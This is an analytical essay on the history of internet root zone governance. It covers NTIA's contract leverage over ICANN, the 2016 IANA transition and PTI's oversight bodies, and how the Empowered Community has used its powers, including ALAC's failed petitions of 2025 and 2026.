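Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director and a persistent critic of the organisation, disputed this account in a reader comment under CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014). He argued that NTIA could abandon its own procedure at any time and send Verisign instructions that ICANN had never seen. He also believed that NTIA had overruled ICANN on .us, the American country code. He offered no documents for the .us claim, so it is weak evidence against the official record. His general point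 is stronger, because the slides described NTIA's practice and nothing in them prevented a later administration from changing it.

Using the power against another country would still have been risky. Auerbach noted that the root server operators had no legal duty to publish the file they received. If the US government had ordered Verisign to delete .ru, for example, some operators might have refused to publish the changed file, and the root could have split.

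### The leverage in the contract

NTIA's power to award the IANA contract to another organization was a more practical source of influence, and NTIA used it in 2011 and 2012.

On 10 November 2011 NTIA invited bids for a contract that would start the following April (SAM Daily, 2011). ICANN, which had done the work for more than a decade, submitted a bid, but in March 2012 NTIA announced that no bid had met the requirements of the global community. NTIA opened a second tender in April, with the start date moved to 1 October (SAM Daily, 2012), and ICANN won. The new contract ran for three years, with two options to extend it by two years each.

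NTIA got new terms out of the process, which it couldn't have done if its role had been purely clerical. It said in *Commerce Department Awards Contract for Management of Key Internet Functions to ICANN* that the new requirements would ensure respect for the policies that internet communities had made. It is hard to know how real the threat of replacement was, since no rival had ICANN's experience and moving the work would itself have threatened stability, but ICANN still had to bid twice.

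The Congressional Research Service described NTIA's wider role as a "backstop". NTIA couldn't veto ICANN's policies, but internet users could expect the government to step in if ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job, or fell under the control of one interest. The government could also express its wishes informally, as it did in 2005 over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography.

People tended to describe the role in ways that suited them. NTIA's slides and Strickling's testimony date from when the agency was trying to persuade Congress that giving up the role was safe, and calling it clerical helped its case. Opponents of the change had reason to stress that the role was a backstop. Both descriptions were accurate, because the daily work was routine and the contract mattered mainly when something went wrong.

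### Why other governments objected

The White Paper gave governments an advisory role, but the United States government approved every change to the root zone, including changes to other countries' domains. The European Union had already criticised the American draft in March 1998, according to the European Commission's *Internet Governance* (1998), and the complaint grew as the promised date for American withdrawal passed.

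The dispute reached its height at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting whose final session was in Tunis in 2005. Governments there argued at length about sovereignty and American control. According to Mueller, the summit failed to settle the dispute. It created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society discuss these issues but don't make binding decisions.

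CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone* reported that, after ICANN's Paris meeting in 2008, NTIA wrote to ICANN that it had no plans even to discuss changing the roles in managing the root zone. When NTIA put the IANA contract out to tender, only American companies could compete. The European Commission said it was uncomfortable with that rule, according to TechCentral.ie's *ICANN to keep control over IANA Internet root until 2015*.

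In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise the treaty on international telecommunications. American diplomats opposed giving governments more power over the internet. Other delegations replied that the United States already had such power and was refusing to share it. Mueller said they were "beating the US over the head with the contradiction". The objection was effective because a government could support the multistakeholder model and still ask why one state had authority over it.

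### Snowden, Montevideo and NETmundial

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began revealing the extent of American surveillance of the internet. ICANN played no part in the surveillance, and access to the root zone file, which anyone can read, would not have helped the agency intercept messages. Mueller accepts that ICANN and the surveillance had no operational connection but thinks linking them politically was not entirely unfair. The United States had asked other countries to trust it as a neutral steward, and the revelations made it much harder for them to do so.

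On 7 October 2013 the heads of ten organisations that ran the internet's technical systems, including ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the five regional internet registries, distanced themselves from the US government by issuing the Montevideo Statement. They called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments taking part on an equal footing. The US government could no longer say that the engineers were content with its role, because ICANN's own chief executive had signed a request to change it.

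Brazil, whose president had been a target of the surveillance, agreed to host a conference on internet governance called NETmundial. The Brazilian government had long defended state sovereignty, but it also argued that the United States should not be in charge of a multistakeholder body. At the conference, speakers from government, business and civil society lined up separately and took turns speaking as equals. Mueller called it the peak of "multi-stakeholderism".

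NETmundial opened in São Paulo in late April 2014, almost six weeks after the United States announced that it would give up its role. The decision therefore can't have been a result of the meeting, though officials knew the meeting was coming and had a reason to act before it opened.

### Why Washington let go

NTIA explained its decision by saying that the American role had always been meant to be temporary, that ICANN had matured, and that international support for the multistakeholder model was growing. The White Paper confirms that the role was meant to be temporary, but it set a deadline of 2000, and as late as July 2012 NTIA awarded a contract that could have run until 2019. The original plan can't explain why the government waited more than thirteen years past its own deadline and then acted.

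Mueller's *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) is the fullest account of the delay and the change of mind. According to the Internet Governance Project, which he runs, the book argues that ICANN's founders wanted an institution independent of states, that American control compromised that idea, and that ICANN's instability and weak accountability in its early years helped prolong that control. In his interview with Hendrix, Mueller gave the example of ICANN's elections. The Commerce Department had asked ICANN to let its members help choose the Board, but ICANN delayed for years and reduced the number of elected seats. When critics such as Auerbach won seats, the other directors isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. The US government concluded that it couldn't yet give up control of ICANN because so few people trusted the organisation.

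In Mueller's account, the Dubai conference convinced the Obama administration that it could defend private governance abroad only by giving up its own special position, and Snowden's disclosures added to the pressure. The dates are consistent with this, since NTIA renewed the contract five months before Dubai and announced its withdrawal fifteen months after. But Mueller said only that the administration "somehow" became convinced, without explaining who persuaded it. He also wasn't neutral, since he had campaigned for elected directors and supported the transition.

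Foreign pressure clearly mattered in NTIA's decision to withdraw, but the agency refused in advance to hand its role to governments. The terms of the withdrawal therefore don't fit the description given by Senator Ted Cruz and other Republican opponents, who called the decision a surrender of the internet to Russia and China.

ICANN also had a motive. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quoted Mueller's comment at the time that "like all organizations, ICANN wants to achieve autonomy and strengthen itself". That helps explain why its chief executive signed the Montevideo Statement, but not why the government agreed. The best reading is that Washington returned to its 1998 plan once keeping control had begun to cause it more trouble abroad than control was worth.

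### The announcement of 14 March 2014

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to transfer its role to the "global multistakeholder community". It asked ICANN to bring together those affected, including engineers, address registries, top-level domain operators and Verisign, to propose how to make the transfer. Verisign's work on the root zone would need a parallel transition, because NTIA (2014) considered its agreement with the company "inextricably intertwined" with the IANA contract.

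The technical organisations and Hamadoun Touré, the head of the ITU, welcomed the decision. Mueller was more cautious. He warned that others in the internet community would have to keep ICANN in check, because it would be convening the talks on who should supervise it.

NTIA set conditions. A proposal needed broad support, and it had to:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model;
- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the domain name system;
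- meet the needs of the customers and partners who relied on IANA;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would not accept any proposal that replaced its role with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". This ruled out the ITU and any new treaty body. Both houses of Congress had already passed resolutions supporting the multistakeholder model. The existing contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, but NTIA could extend it to 2019 if no acceptable plan emerged.

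## How the IANA transition was negotiated and carried out

NTIA's announcement meant that ICANN's participants had to decide who would supervise the record-keeping once the IANA contract lapsed. They also had to replace the threat of losing the contract with another restraint on ICANN as a whole.

ICANN ran two separate processes, one on oversight of the IANA functions and the other on ICANN's accountability to its participants. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA described the two as "directly linked" and said that both had to be settled before any transition took place.

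### Three communities, three proposals

In June 2014 ICANN announced a coordination group for the IANA transition, with 30 members from 13 communities. The group asked the people who relied on each IANA function to propose arrangements for it, and then combined the proposals into one plan.

The five regional internet registries formed a team to write the numbers proposal. They wanted ICANN to keep doing the work, but under a contract with them that set measurable service levels. A committee from all five regions would advise on ICANN's performance. The IETF's working group on protocol parameters asked for less change, since the IETF was happy with its existing agreements with ICANN. Both groups finished in January 2015.

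The working group on names, which had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, missed that deadline. It faced a harder problem than the address registries and the IETF, which were outside bodies that could hold ICANN to an agreement. Policy for names was made inside ICANN, so without NTIA there was no obvious outsider to sign a contract with ICANN.

Some participants wanted to create a new organisation to hold the contract. This would have kept an outside check on ICANN, but somebody would have had to supervise the new organisation. Others wanted to give ICANN authority over the work and strengthen the controls on ICANN, which was simpler but left ICANN judging its own performance.

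The group settled on a mixture in which ICANN would take over NTIA's role as overseer and a new ICANN affiliate would take over ICANN's role as operator. The affiliate, called Post-Transition IANA in the plan, became Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). Because ICANN would control both sides of the contract, how well the arrangement worked would depend on how much power the participants had over ICANN. The IANA plan therefore couldn't go ahead without the accountability plan, which created the Empowered Community to give them that power.

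A cross-community working group wrote the accountability plan. It tested its ideas against 37 imagined crises, including insolvency, a refusal to process root zone changes and the capture of ICANN by one interest. It left less urgent topics for a second phase after the transition.

ICANN counts 800 hours of meetings and more than 32,000 emails in the whole transition effort. These figures measure the amount of work but not how widely it was shared, and few organisations can spare someone for two years of meetings.

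The work overran, so in August 2015 NTIA extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. The ICANN Board accepted both plans on 10 March 2016 and sent them to NTIA, which hired Harvard's Berkman Center to review the IANA proposal independently. The Board adopted new bylaws on 27 May, and NTIA announced on 9 June that the plan met the conditions it had set in 2014. On 16 August it told ICANN that it would let the contract expire "barring any significant impediment".

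### PTI and the bodies that watch it

PTI is legally separate from ICANN but not independent of it, since ICANN funds it and appoints three of its five directors. ICANN's Nominating Committee proposes the other two. This legal separation makes it easier to see what the naming work costs and how well PTI does it, and would make it easier to move the work out of ICANN.

The naming contract requires PTI to stay out of policy-making and keep a presence in the United States. PTI must also publish an audit report within 15 days of the end of each month, listing every request to change the root zone and its outcome.

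The Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's service levels every month. Its members come mainly from the registries, which are PTI's direct customers, and other ICANN groups send liaisons. A registry with a complaint goes first to PTI's staff and then to PTI's management, which must tell the committee. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the registry can go to ICANN's Ombuds, who handles complaints of unfair treatment.

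About every five years, a larger team carries out an IANA Naming Function Review. The team goes beyond the monthly figures to assess whether the contract still meets customers' needs, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. Not counting liaisons, the second review team had 12 members, including three appointed by the country-code organisation and two by the generic registries. Changes to the contract need a supermajority in both the GNSO and ccNSO councils.

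The bylaws also protect the generic registries. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025), the review team may not publish a proposed recommendation or send it to the Board if it would affect these registries' services and their appointee opposes it. This rule stops reviewers from using a review of PTI to impose new duties on registries, but it also lets one industry appointee keep a recommendation from public view.

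The IANA numbering services are monitored separately. PTI publishes monthly reports, and the five address registries combine them into a yearly summary. The IANA Numbering Services Review Committee then invites public comment for 30 days before it reports.

| Function | Agreement | Who checks the work | How customers could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Contract between ICANN and PTI | Customer Standing Committee monthly; a review team about every five years | A special review, followed by votes of several ICANN bodies |
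| Numbers | Service level agreement between the five address registries and ICANN | Review Committee yearly | The registries can end the agreement |
| Protocol parameters | Memorandum between the IETF and ICANN, with yearly service commitments | The IETF and the Internet Architecture Board | The IETF can withdraw on six months' notice |

### Moving the work away from ICANN

Articles 18 and 19 of ICANN's bylaws make "separation", the transfer of the naming work to another operator, a last resort. The Customer Standing Committee must first try to get PTI to fix the problem. If that fails, the GNSO and ccNSO councils can call a special review, but only if each approves it by a supermajority.

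The special review team can recommend creating a working group on separation. The recommendation needs a supermajority vote in both councils and the Board's approval. The working group might then propose a tender for a new operator or separating PTI from ICANN. Its proposal needs the same approvals, and the Empowered Community can reject the Board's decision.

Nobody has started this procedure. PTI's record has given them no reason to, so its disuse is little evidence of whether it would work. It is certainly slower than the old arrangement, because NTIA could reopen the contract to bidders on its own authority, as it did in 2012. Requiring so many votes protects PTI from hasty or self-interested attempts to take away its work, but it also weakens the threat of losing that work, especially as the Board must agree to take it from its own affiliate.

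The negotiators made it somewhat easier to hand the IANA work to a new operator. The IETF's trust now holds the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain name, so a new operator could continue under the same name. PTI's contract also requires a plan for moving the work to a successor. The second review team suggested that ICANN make sure this plan is public and shows when it was last reviewed.

### A root zone change after the transition

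NTIA's disappearance removed a step from the process. Suppose again that a registry wants to replace one of its name servers:

1. The registry submits its request through PTI's Root Zone Management System, which acknowledges it automatically.
2. PTI tests the new server. If it fails, the registry corrects the fault and PTI tests again.
3. The contacts listed for the domain confirm that they want the change, and PTI reviews the request.
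4. PTI runs a supplemental technical check and sends the change to Verisign.
5. Verisign edits the root zone, signs the new version and distributes it. PTI tells the registry that the change is complete.

Verisign now makes changes to the root zone under an agreement with ICANN. Before a country-code domain is created or moved to a new operator, PTI prepares a report, and the ICANN Board confirms that PTI followed the proper procedure.

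Removing the NTIA step changed little in routine work, since NTIA had never refused a request. The larger change was that Verisign no longer answers to the US government for its work on the root zone. ICANN now directs PTI, which checks requests, and has a contract with Verisign, which carries them out. Outsiders can see what PTI has done from its monthly audit reports, but only afterwards.

### The fight in Washington

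Congress had no direct authority over ICANN, but it controlled NTIA's budget. In May 2014, two months after the announcement, the House voted 229 to 178 to bar NTIA from spending money on giving up its role. A version of that ban became law in December, as a rider to the spending act for the fiscal year ending in September 2015. Congress renewed the ban for the following year.

The renewed ban covered only giving up the role, so NTIA was able to spend 2016 reviewing the plan and preparing to leave. Congress also specified that the ban would not apply in fiscal year 2017, which began on 1 October 2016, so it expired at the same time as the contract. Stopgap spending laws usually carry the previous year's conditions forward, so without this clause the ban could have continued.

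The riders probably did not delay the transition. The names group had already missed its deadline, and NTIA extended the contract in August 2015, four months before Congress renewed the ban.

Other members of Congress preferred to supervise the process. An early version of their bill, the DOTCOM Act, would have made NTIA wait for a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The version the House passed in June 2015, by 378 votes to 25, would instead have required NTIA to certify that the plan met NTIA's conditions and then wait 30 legislative days. The wide margin suggests that most members wanted a chance to examine the transition and would have accepted it. The Senate never passed the bill.

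Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the transition. On 8 June 2016, the day before NTIA approved the plan, he introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have barred NTIA from giving up its role unless Congress passed a law allowing it. He argued that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor the internet. In September he held a hearing and pressed for a new ban in the stopgap spending bill, but Congress passed the bill without one.

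Cruz's bill would also have required NTIA to certify that the United States had secured sole ownership of .gov and .mil. Concern about losing them had some basis, because no contract with ICANN guaranteed American control of either domain. In June 2016 ICANN promised NTIA in writing that it would not transfer them without the agency's express approval, but critics wanted a binding contract.

Opponents also made a constitutional argument. Only Congress may dispose of federal property, and they argued that the IANA contract, or the root zone file itself, was federal property. NTIA replied that no property was involved, and that an agency that could buy a service without special legislation could also stop buying it. In September 2015, Cruz and three other Republicans asked the GAO to examine the question. The GAO concluded a year later that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property.

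NTIA had the better argument. The root zone file is a public list of information that registries supply, and agencies routinely let contracts expire. The opponents' strongest points were not about property law. The government was giving up influence that it could not easily recover, and Congress had never voted to approve that.

On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in a federal court in Texas. They made the property argument and added that ICANN might restrict speech once it was free of American supervision. They asked the judge to halt the transition while the case went on. He heard them on 30 September and refused, and the contract expired that night. He had ruled only on the temporary halt, so no court gave a final ruling on the property question.

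### What the two sides predicted

ICANN (2016) announced the expiry on 1 October and promised that internet users would "see no change or difference in their experience". This prediction was correct, and it was easy to make because most of the same people kept doing the same work.

Opponents' most serious prediction was that a foreign government or United Nations agency would take control of the root zone. None has done so so far, and the United States still runs .gov and .mil. Influence within ICANN is harder to observe than control of the root zone, but the IANA contract never prevented governments from seeking more influence through the GAC or their own national laws.

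People who wanted a delay argued that the decision would be irreversible, and they were largely right. NTIA's role had no basis in statute, so once the contract lapsed, a later administration could restore that role only with ICANN's agreement or a new law.

Supporters argued that giving up the role would strengthen the case against putting governments in charge of the internet. The transition removed the contradiction that foreign diplomats had used against the United States in Dubai. It is much harder to say whether it changed any government's position, since nobody can know what would have happened if NTIA had kept the contract.

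The hardest technical job in the first years after the transition was replacing the cryptographic key that resolvers use to verify the root zone. If a resolver still had only the old key after the change, its users could lose access to most names. ICANN saw signs that some resolvers weren't ready and postponed the change for a year, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. It used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators, and replaced the key successfully in October 2018. A second replacement followed a schedule running from 2024 to 2026.

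### Ten years of service

PTI's naming work has 64 measured thresholds. Some concern how quickly PTI acknowledges a request, and others how long its technical checks take. ICANN found that PTI met all of them in June 2025, November 2025 and January 2026. It missed one in each of July 2025, September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, each time because a technical check was too slow. In May, for example, results took 12.69 minutes against a target of ten.

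IANA missed four thresholds in December 2025, the worst of these months. A software bug stalled outgoing email from the Root Zone Management System, and IANA recorded a delay of more than 16 hours for messages that should leave within a minute. Staff sent notifications by hand until they could fix the bug. The Customer Standing Committee rated the month "satisfactory" and found "no cause for concern" (ICANN, *CSC Findings of IANA Naming Function Performance Report*, 2026).

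In those eight months PTI met 504 of 512 thresholds, or 98.4%. The percentage is a crude measure, because it counts a 16-hour delay the same as a technical check that runs three minutes over. It can also make PTI look worse than it is, because the second review team found that a customer's own systems had caused several apparent failures. None of the eight misses involved a wrong entry in the root zone, the mistake that would do the most harm.

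PTI has a similar record on the IANA numbering services. It met its targets in nearly all areas during 2025, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026), which summarises the Review Committee's findings on speed, accuracy and reliability.

Both naming function reviews were also favourable. ICANN's *IFR Final Report* (2021) concluded that PTI worked very efficiently and met its customers' needs. The second review team read PTI's annual customer survey and monthly reports, briefed the generic registries and held an open session in November 2024, where nobody raised a performance problem. The team found no area where PTI fell short. No customer had ever escalated a complaint to the Ombuds.

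The second team made four modest recommendations. It wanted the contract to stop specifying details of the system that authenticates DNS records, because good practice changes faster than the contract, and to name an authority on the subject instead. The team had looked for such an authority but couldn't identify one. It also asked ICANN to publish the contract with its amendments included, after the team had spent time on problems that earlier amendments had already fixed. The fourth recommendation concerned the timing of reviews. The Board approved all four on 14 September 2025.

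It is a little embarrassing for ICANN that the reviewers had trouble finding the current text of a contract that is meant to be transparent. A more serious weakness is that the team didn't compare PTI's service levels with those of the previous review period, although the bylaws required it to. The team reasoned that nothing recommended in the first review would have affected the figures, but the comparison is meant to show whether service is getting better or worse, whatever the cause.

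Registries depend on PTI and would have good reason to complain if it performed badly. Their committee, two review teams and the separate body for numbers all found its work sound. This is good evidence that a private operator can maintain the lists reliably without a government contract. It is weaker evidence that the new oversight bodies are effective, because they have never had to deal with an operator that was failing or refusing to cooperate.

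### Fewer reviews from 2026

ICANN has since lightened the oversight. Under the old bylaws, each naming function review had to begin within five years of the start of the previous one. Since a review takes 12 to 18 months and ICANN then needs time to carry out the recommendations, the second review team started work before anyone could tell what the first had achieved. The second team therefore recommended counting the five years from the date a team submits its final report to the Board.

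The Board approved that change to Article 18 on 3 May 2026, along with changes to Article 17, which governs the Customer Standing Committee. The CADE Project reports that the committee's members and liaisons may now have alternates, and that ICANN will review the committee's effectiveness every five years instead of every three. Some details of how the committee operates moved from the bylaws to its charter.

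ICANN had put both amendments out for 40 days of public comment in February, according to ICANN's *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 (Customer Standing Committee) and 18* (2026), and the Board adopted them unaltered. Because they changed "fundamental" bylaws, the Empowered Community also had to approve them. Its five groups had until 2 July to respond, and silence would count as abstention. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified the result on 3 July. The GNSO, the ccNSO, the ASO and ALAC had approved the changes, one more group than the bylaws required. The GAC was not among those approving.

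The second review began in September 2023, and its team wrote to the Board about its final report on 4 September 2025. The third must therefore begin by about September 2030, instead of by 2028 under the old rule. Given PTI's record, two more years without a full review is a small risk, and the monthly checks continue. But the new rule counts from the end of the previous review, so a stalled review would also delay the next one. The second team recognized this problem and asked the Board to have procedures in place to prevent it.

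## The powers of the Empowered Community and how they have been used

Before October 2016, ICANN's participants could write policy, advise the Board and nominate directors, but they couldn't overrule the Board, which set the budget and could amend the bylaws by a two-thirds vote of its members. Only the other directors could remove a sitting director. Once NTIA could no longer threaten to move the IANA contract elsewhere, nobody outside the Board would have strong leverage over the directors.

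### Members, a single member or a designator

The working group on accountability wanted ICANN's participants to have powers that a court would enforce, because the Board could amend a promise in the bylaws. California law lets a nonprofit give legal power over its board to members or to designators, and the group spent much of 2015 choosing between them.

Its first draft would have made ICANN's supporting organizations and advisory committees members of the corporation. California statute gives members of a nonprofit extensive rights, such as voting on dissolving the corporation and suing directors on its behalf. But each group would have needed its own legal form, which some resisted, and one group with a grievance might have gone to court without the others.

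The August 2015 draft gave membership to a single new entity, through which the groups would act jointly. This removed the risk that one group would sue on its own. ICANN's Board still objected, partly because the single member would hold all of a member's statutory rights, including some that the working group didn't want it to use. That autumn the working group settled on a sole designator, whose main statutory right is to appoint and remove directors.

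The designator model was chosen because it supplied the most important power with less disruption to the corporation, and because the Board would accept it in time to finish the transition. Its disadvantage is that most of the community's other powers come from the bylaws rather than statute. If the Board ignored the rejection of a budget, the groups could claim that ICANN had broken its bylaws and, as a last resort, replace the directors.

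### What the Empowered Community can enforce

ICANN's bylaws make the designator, the Empowered Community, a nonprofit association under California law. Its members are the five Decisional Participants: the GNSO, the ccNSO, the ASO, ALAC and the GAC. It can't own property or employ anyone, and its address is ICANN's head office. Each group sends one representative to its administration, and the representative must act as the group directs. The committees on security and on the root servers have no vote.

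This legal form allows the Empowered Community to sue. ICANN promises in its bylaws not to dispute that the association is a legal person. In a case about appointing or removing directors, ICANN also generally can't object that the community should have tried its internal procedures first. Before taking office, every director except the chief executive signs a letter of resignation that takes effect if the community removes them, so a removed director would have little basis for contesting the decision.

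If the Board refuses to carry out one of the community's decisions, any group that supported the decision can ask for mediation. If mediation fails, the groups can bring a joint arbitration claim against ICANN.

### The powers and their thresholds

The Empowered Community can reject ICANN's budgets, its operating and strategic plans, changes to its standard bylaws, and certain decisions about PTI. ICANN needs the Community's approval before changing its fundamental bylaws or articles of incorporation, or selling its main assets. The Community can also remove individual directors without giving a legal cause, or recall all of them except the chief executive.

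The Empowered Community's power to appoint directors is a formality, because it must accept whoever the nominating bodies choose. It must also consent "without deliberation" when three-quarters of the directors vote to remove another director.

The procedures are in Annex D of the bylaws. An individual asks one of the five groups to adopt a petition, and that group usually has to find at least one other to support it. ICANN then holds a public forum to discuss the issue, without a vote, and the groups decide afterwards. The table gives the normal deadlines, which ICANN can extend in some cases so that the forum coincides with one of its public meetings.

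| Decision | First step | Early support from other groups | Forum and decision | Needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a fundamental bylaw change, a change to the articles or a sale of main assets | Board gives notice | None | Forum within 30 days, then 21 days to decide | 3 groups for, at most 1 against |
| Reject a standard bylaw change | A group accepts a petition within 21 days of notice | 1 within 7 days | Forum within 21 days, then 21 days to decide | 3 for, at most 1 against |
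| Reject a budget, a plan or certain decisions about PTI | A group accepts a petition within 21 days of notice | 1 within 7 days | Forum within 21 days, then 21 days to decide | 4 for, at most 1 against |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | A group accepts a petition within 21 days of receiving it | 1 within 7 days | Forum within 21 days, then 21 days to decide | 3 for, at most 1 against |
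| Remove a director whom another body nominated | That body accepts a petition within 21 days | None | Forum within 21 days, 7 days of comments, then 21 days to decide | Three-quarters support within that body |
| Recall the Board | A group accepts a petition within 21 days | 2 within 7 days | Forum within 21 days, then 21 days to decide | 4 for, at most 1 against |
| Bring a joint arbitration claim | A group petitions after mediation | 1 within 21 days | Forum within 30 days, then 21 days to decide | 3 for, at most 1 against |

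Rejecting a bylaw change or recalling the Board can therefore take 70 days. The petitioning group and its supporters can end the procedure before, during or after the forum if they agree that the Board has resolved the problem.

Other conditions protect the Board and the policy process. A petition to reject a budget must be based on a significant issue raised during public comment. If a bylaw change comes solely from a policy process, the organisation that ran the process must support the petition to reject it, so the other groups can't use the procedure to undo the GNSO's work. If an attempt to remove a director reaches a forum and fails, nobody can try to remove that director again in the same term. If the groups recall the Board, they must name interim directors at the same time and choose permanent replacements within 120 days.

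A proposal that all five groups decide fails if two of them object. If it needs support from four groups, two abstentions also defeat it, and a group that doesn't reply counts as abstaining. The GAC finds it hard to take a position quickly because many governments have to agree, and another rule limits its vote in disputes over its own advice. If the GAC stays silent, the other four groups must normally all agree to reject a budget or recall the Board.

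By contrast, the Board can't change a fundamental bylaw until three groups actively support the change, so silence blocks it. The groups used this power to approve the 2026 changes to PTI's oversight. The Number Resource Organization, through which the five address registries act together, had invited comments on the changes ahead of ICANN's June meeting in Seville (NRO, 2026).

### The fourth accountability review and the petition of 2025

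Both of ALAC's petitions concerned the Specific Reviews, in which teams from ICANN's community assess ICANN's performance. The bylaws require four kinds, covering accountability and transparency, security, registration data, and competition and consumer trust in domain names. The Board must arrange an accountability review every five years. The third accountability review team began work in late 2018 and delivered its report in May 2020.

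By June 2025 the fourth accountability review (ATRT4) was more than a year late. The Board had already postponed it for a year, and on 19 May 2025 it postponed the review again, with no fixed date. It also told the chief executive to plan a community discussion of the whole system of reviews. The resolution, in ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), began by restating the bylaw duty to hold accountability reviews.

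ALAC responded on 19 June with a petition for a community reconsideration request, which would have required the Board to look at its decision again. *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ALAC accused the Board of "usurping" the community's role and breaching the bylaws. ALAC also warned that the damage to trust could cause ICANN to lose its mandate. The request needed support from three groups and no more than one objection. The other four groups had until 10 July to respond.

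None of the other four groups in the Empowered Community supported ALAC. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* reports that the ccNSO objected because it saw the reviews as a "vicious cycle" and wanted the community to examine their number, purpose and workload before starting another one. The GNSO Council had a motion to decline support for ALAC, but postponed the vote until August, too late to affect the outcome. The ASO and the GAC took no public position. This was the first time any group had tried to use the Empowered Community against an ICANN decision, almost nine years after the transition.

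The ccNSO's wish to reduce the workload was reasonable, because ICANN had still not carried out all the recommendations of the third accountability review, and many review team members are volunteers with other jobs. But a reader commenting under Domain Incite's article pointed out that ATRT4 could have examined the review system as part of its own work. That would have kept the job with an independent team and come closer to meeting the bylaw deadline. This is a good objection, though another full review would also have added to the workload.

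### The rejection petition of 2026

The delay left ICANN in breach of its bylaws, and in February 2026 it proposed amending them to end the breach. The amendment would suspend the duty to start Specific Reviews while the community worked out a new system. After two months of public comment, ICANN (2026) agreed to add regular reporting during the pause. The Board approved the amendment on 3 May, the same day it approved the changes to PTI's oversight. This amendment was a standard bylaw change, so it would take effect unless the Empowered Community rejected it.

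ALAC's members voted on a petition at the end of May. *ALAC filing a Rejection Action Petition Notice* (ICANN At-Large, 2026) records ten votes in favour, two against and one abstention, with two members not voting. The petition is dated 29 May 2026, although its header misprints the year as 2025. ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, signed it on 1 June and emailed it to the other groups' representatives that day, as *ALAC Rejection Action Petition Notice* (Wheeler, 2026) confirms. Christian Wheeler, who works for ICANN and supports the Empowered Community's administration, had originally given 31 May as the deadline but moved it to 1 June after rechecking the dates.

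ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) gave five grounds, chiefly the length of the delay. ALAC calculated that the pause could last 24 months, with a further 90 days before a review had to begin. If the review then took a year, its recommendations might not arrive until September 2029, more than nine years after the previous ones. That gap is a worst case, but it is nearly double the interval intended under the bylaws.

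ALAC also objected to the Board rewriting deadlines it had already missed, because later Boards might conclude that they could do the same. In ALAC (2026), a letter inviting the other groups to support the petition, Zuck suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way".

The other three grounds were less persuasive:

- ALAC complained that ICANN had not properly carried out recommendations from earlier reviews, including one on competition and consumer trust that finished in 2018. This is a fair criticism of ICANN, but it also supports the ccNSO's argument that the community was producing more recommendations than anyone could act on.
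- ALAC thought the Board had given its public comments too little attention. It accepted that the Board had no duty to adopt them, since ALAC had submitted them as ordinary comments and not as formal advice.
- ALAC accused ICANN of putting new top-level domains, and the revenue they would bring, ahead of its reviews. It gave no figures for how ICANN had divided its staff or money between the two.

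ALAC wanted an early, definite date for restarting the reviews, above all the accountability review, and a binding timetable for carrying out the recommendations the Board had already accepted. It did not ask for the old system to continue unchanged.

The petition needed one more supporter by 8 June. Boswinkel (2026), in *Feedback on ALAC's Rejection action petition*, collected the views of country-code managers for the ccNSO Council. Jordan Carter, whose comment two others endorsed, said he sympathised with ALAC's argument in principle. But he said the ccNSO had itself started the process of deferring the reviews and nothing had changed since it last considered the matter, and he wanted people to concentrate on finishing the new system.

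Roelof Meijer of SIDN, which runs the Dutch domain .nl, added that ICANN was breaking its bylaws, which might expose it to a legal challenge, and that the amendment would fix this. He thought the Empowered Community had ample means to respond if the Board ever misused the pause. The ccNSO Council held a special meeting on 7 June and decided not to support the petition, according to *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Reynoso, 2026).

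The ASO also declined to support ALAC's petition. The NRO's executive council had asked the five regional address communities whether to support ALAC, and nobody wrote in favour (NRO, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026). The ASO's letter declining support is dated 9 June (Valdez, *ASO Announcement on ALAC rejection petition*, 2026). The petition had already lapsed by then because no other group had supported it by the end of 8 June.

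ALAC and Meijer disagreed about how much a breach of the bylaws helps people who want a review. Before the amendment removed the old duty, they could point to the breach and perhaps bring a case over it. But an organisation that keeps ignoring a rule is hardly more accountable than one that changes it openly, after public comment and subject to a veto. Meijer was probably right that the amendment was the better course, provided that the pause ends on time. To extend the pause, the Board would presumably need another amendment, which the groups could also reject.

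The episode also showed how much the Empowered Community depends on ICANN's staff. In *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, Wheeler (2026) calculated the deadlines, drafted the notice ending the process and told the groups' representatives that he would send it for them unless anyone objected. This was ordinary secretarial help, and nobody complained. If the groups tried to recall the Board, however, they would rely on employees of the corporation whose directors they wanted to remove.

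### The Review of Reviews

The community discussion that the Board ordered in 2025 became the Review of Reviews. A group drawn from across ICANN now runs it, although Murphy had described it as led by the chief executive. Reviews CCG's *Review of Reviews* (2026), a presentation by that group, lists two members from each supporting organization and advisory committee, two from the Board and two from ICANN's staff. The group's task is to evaluate all the reviews in the bylaws as one system and propose a replacement.

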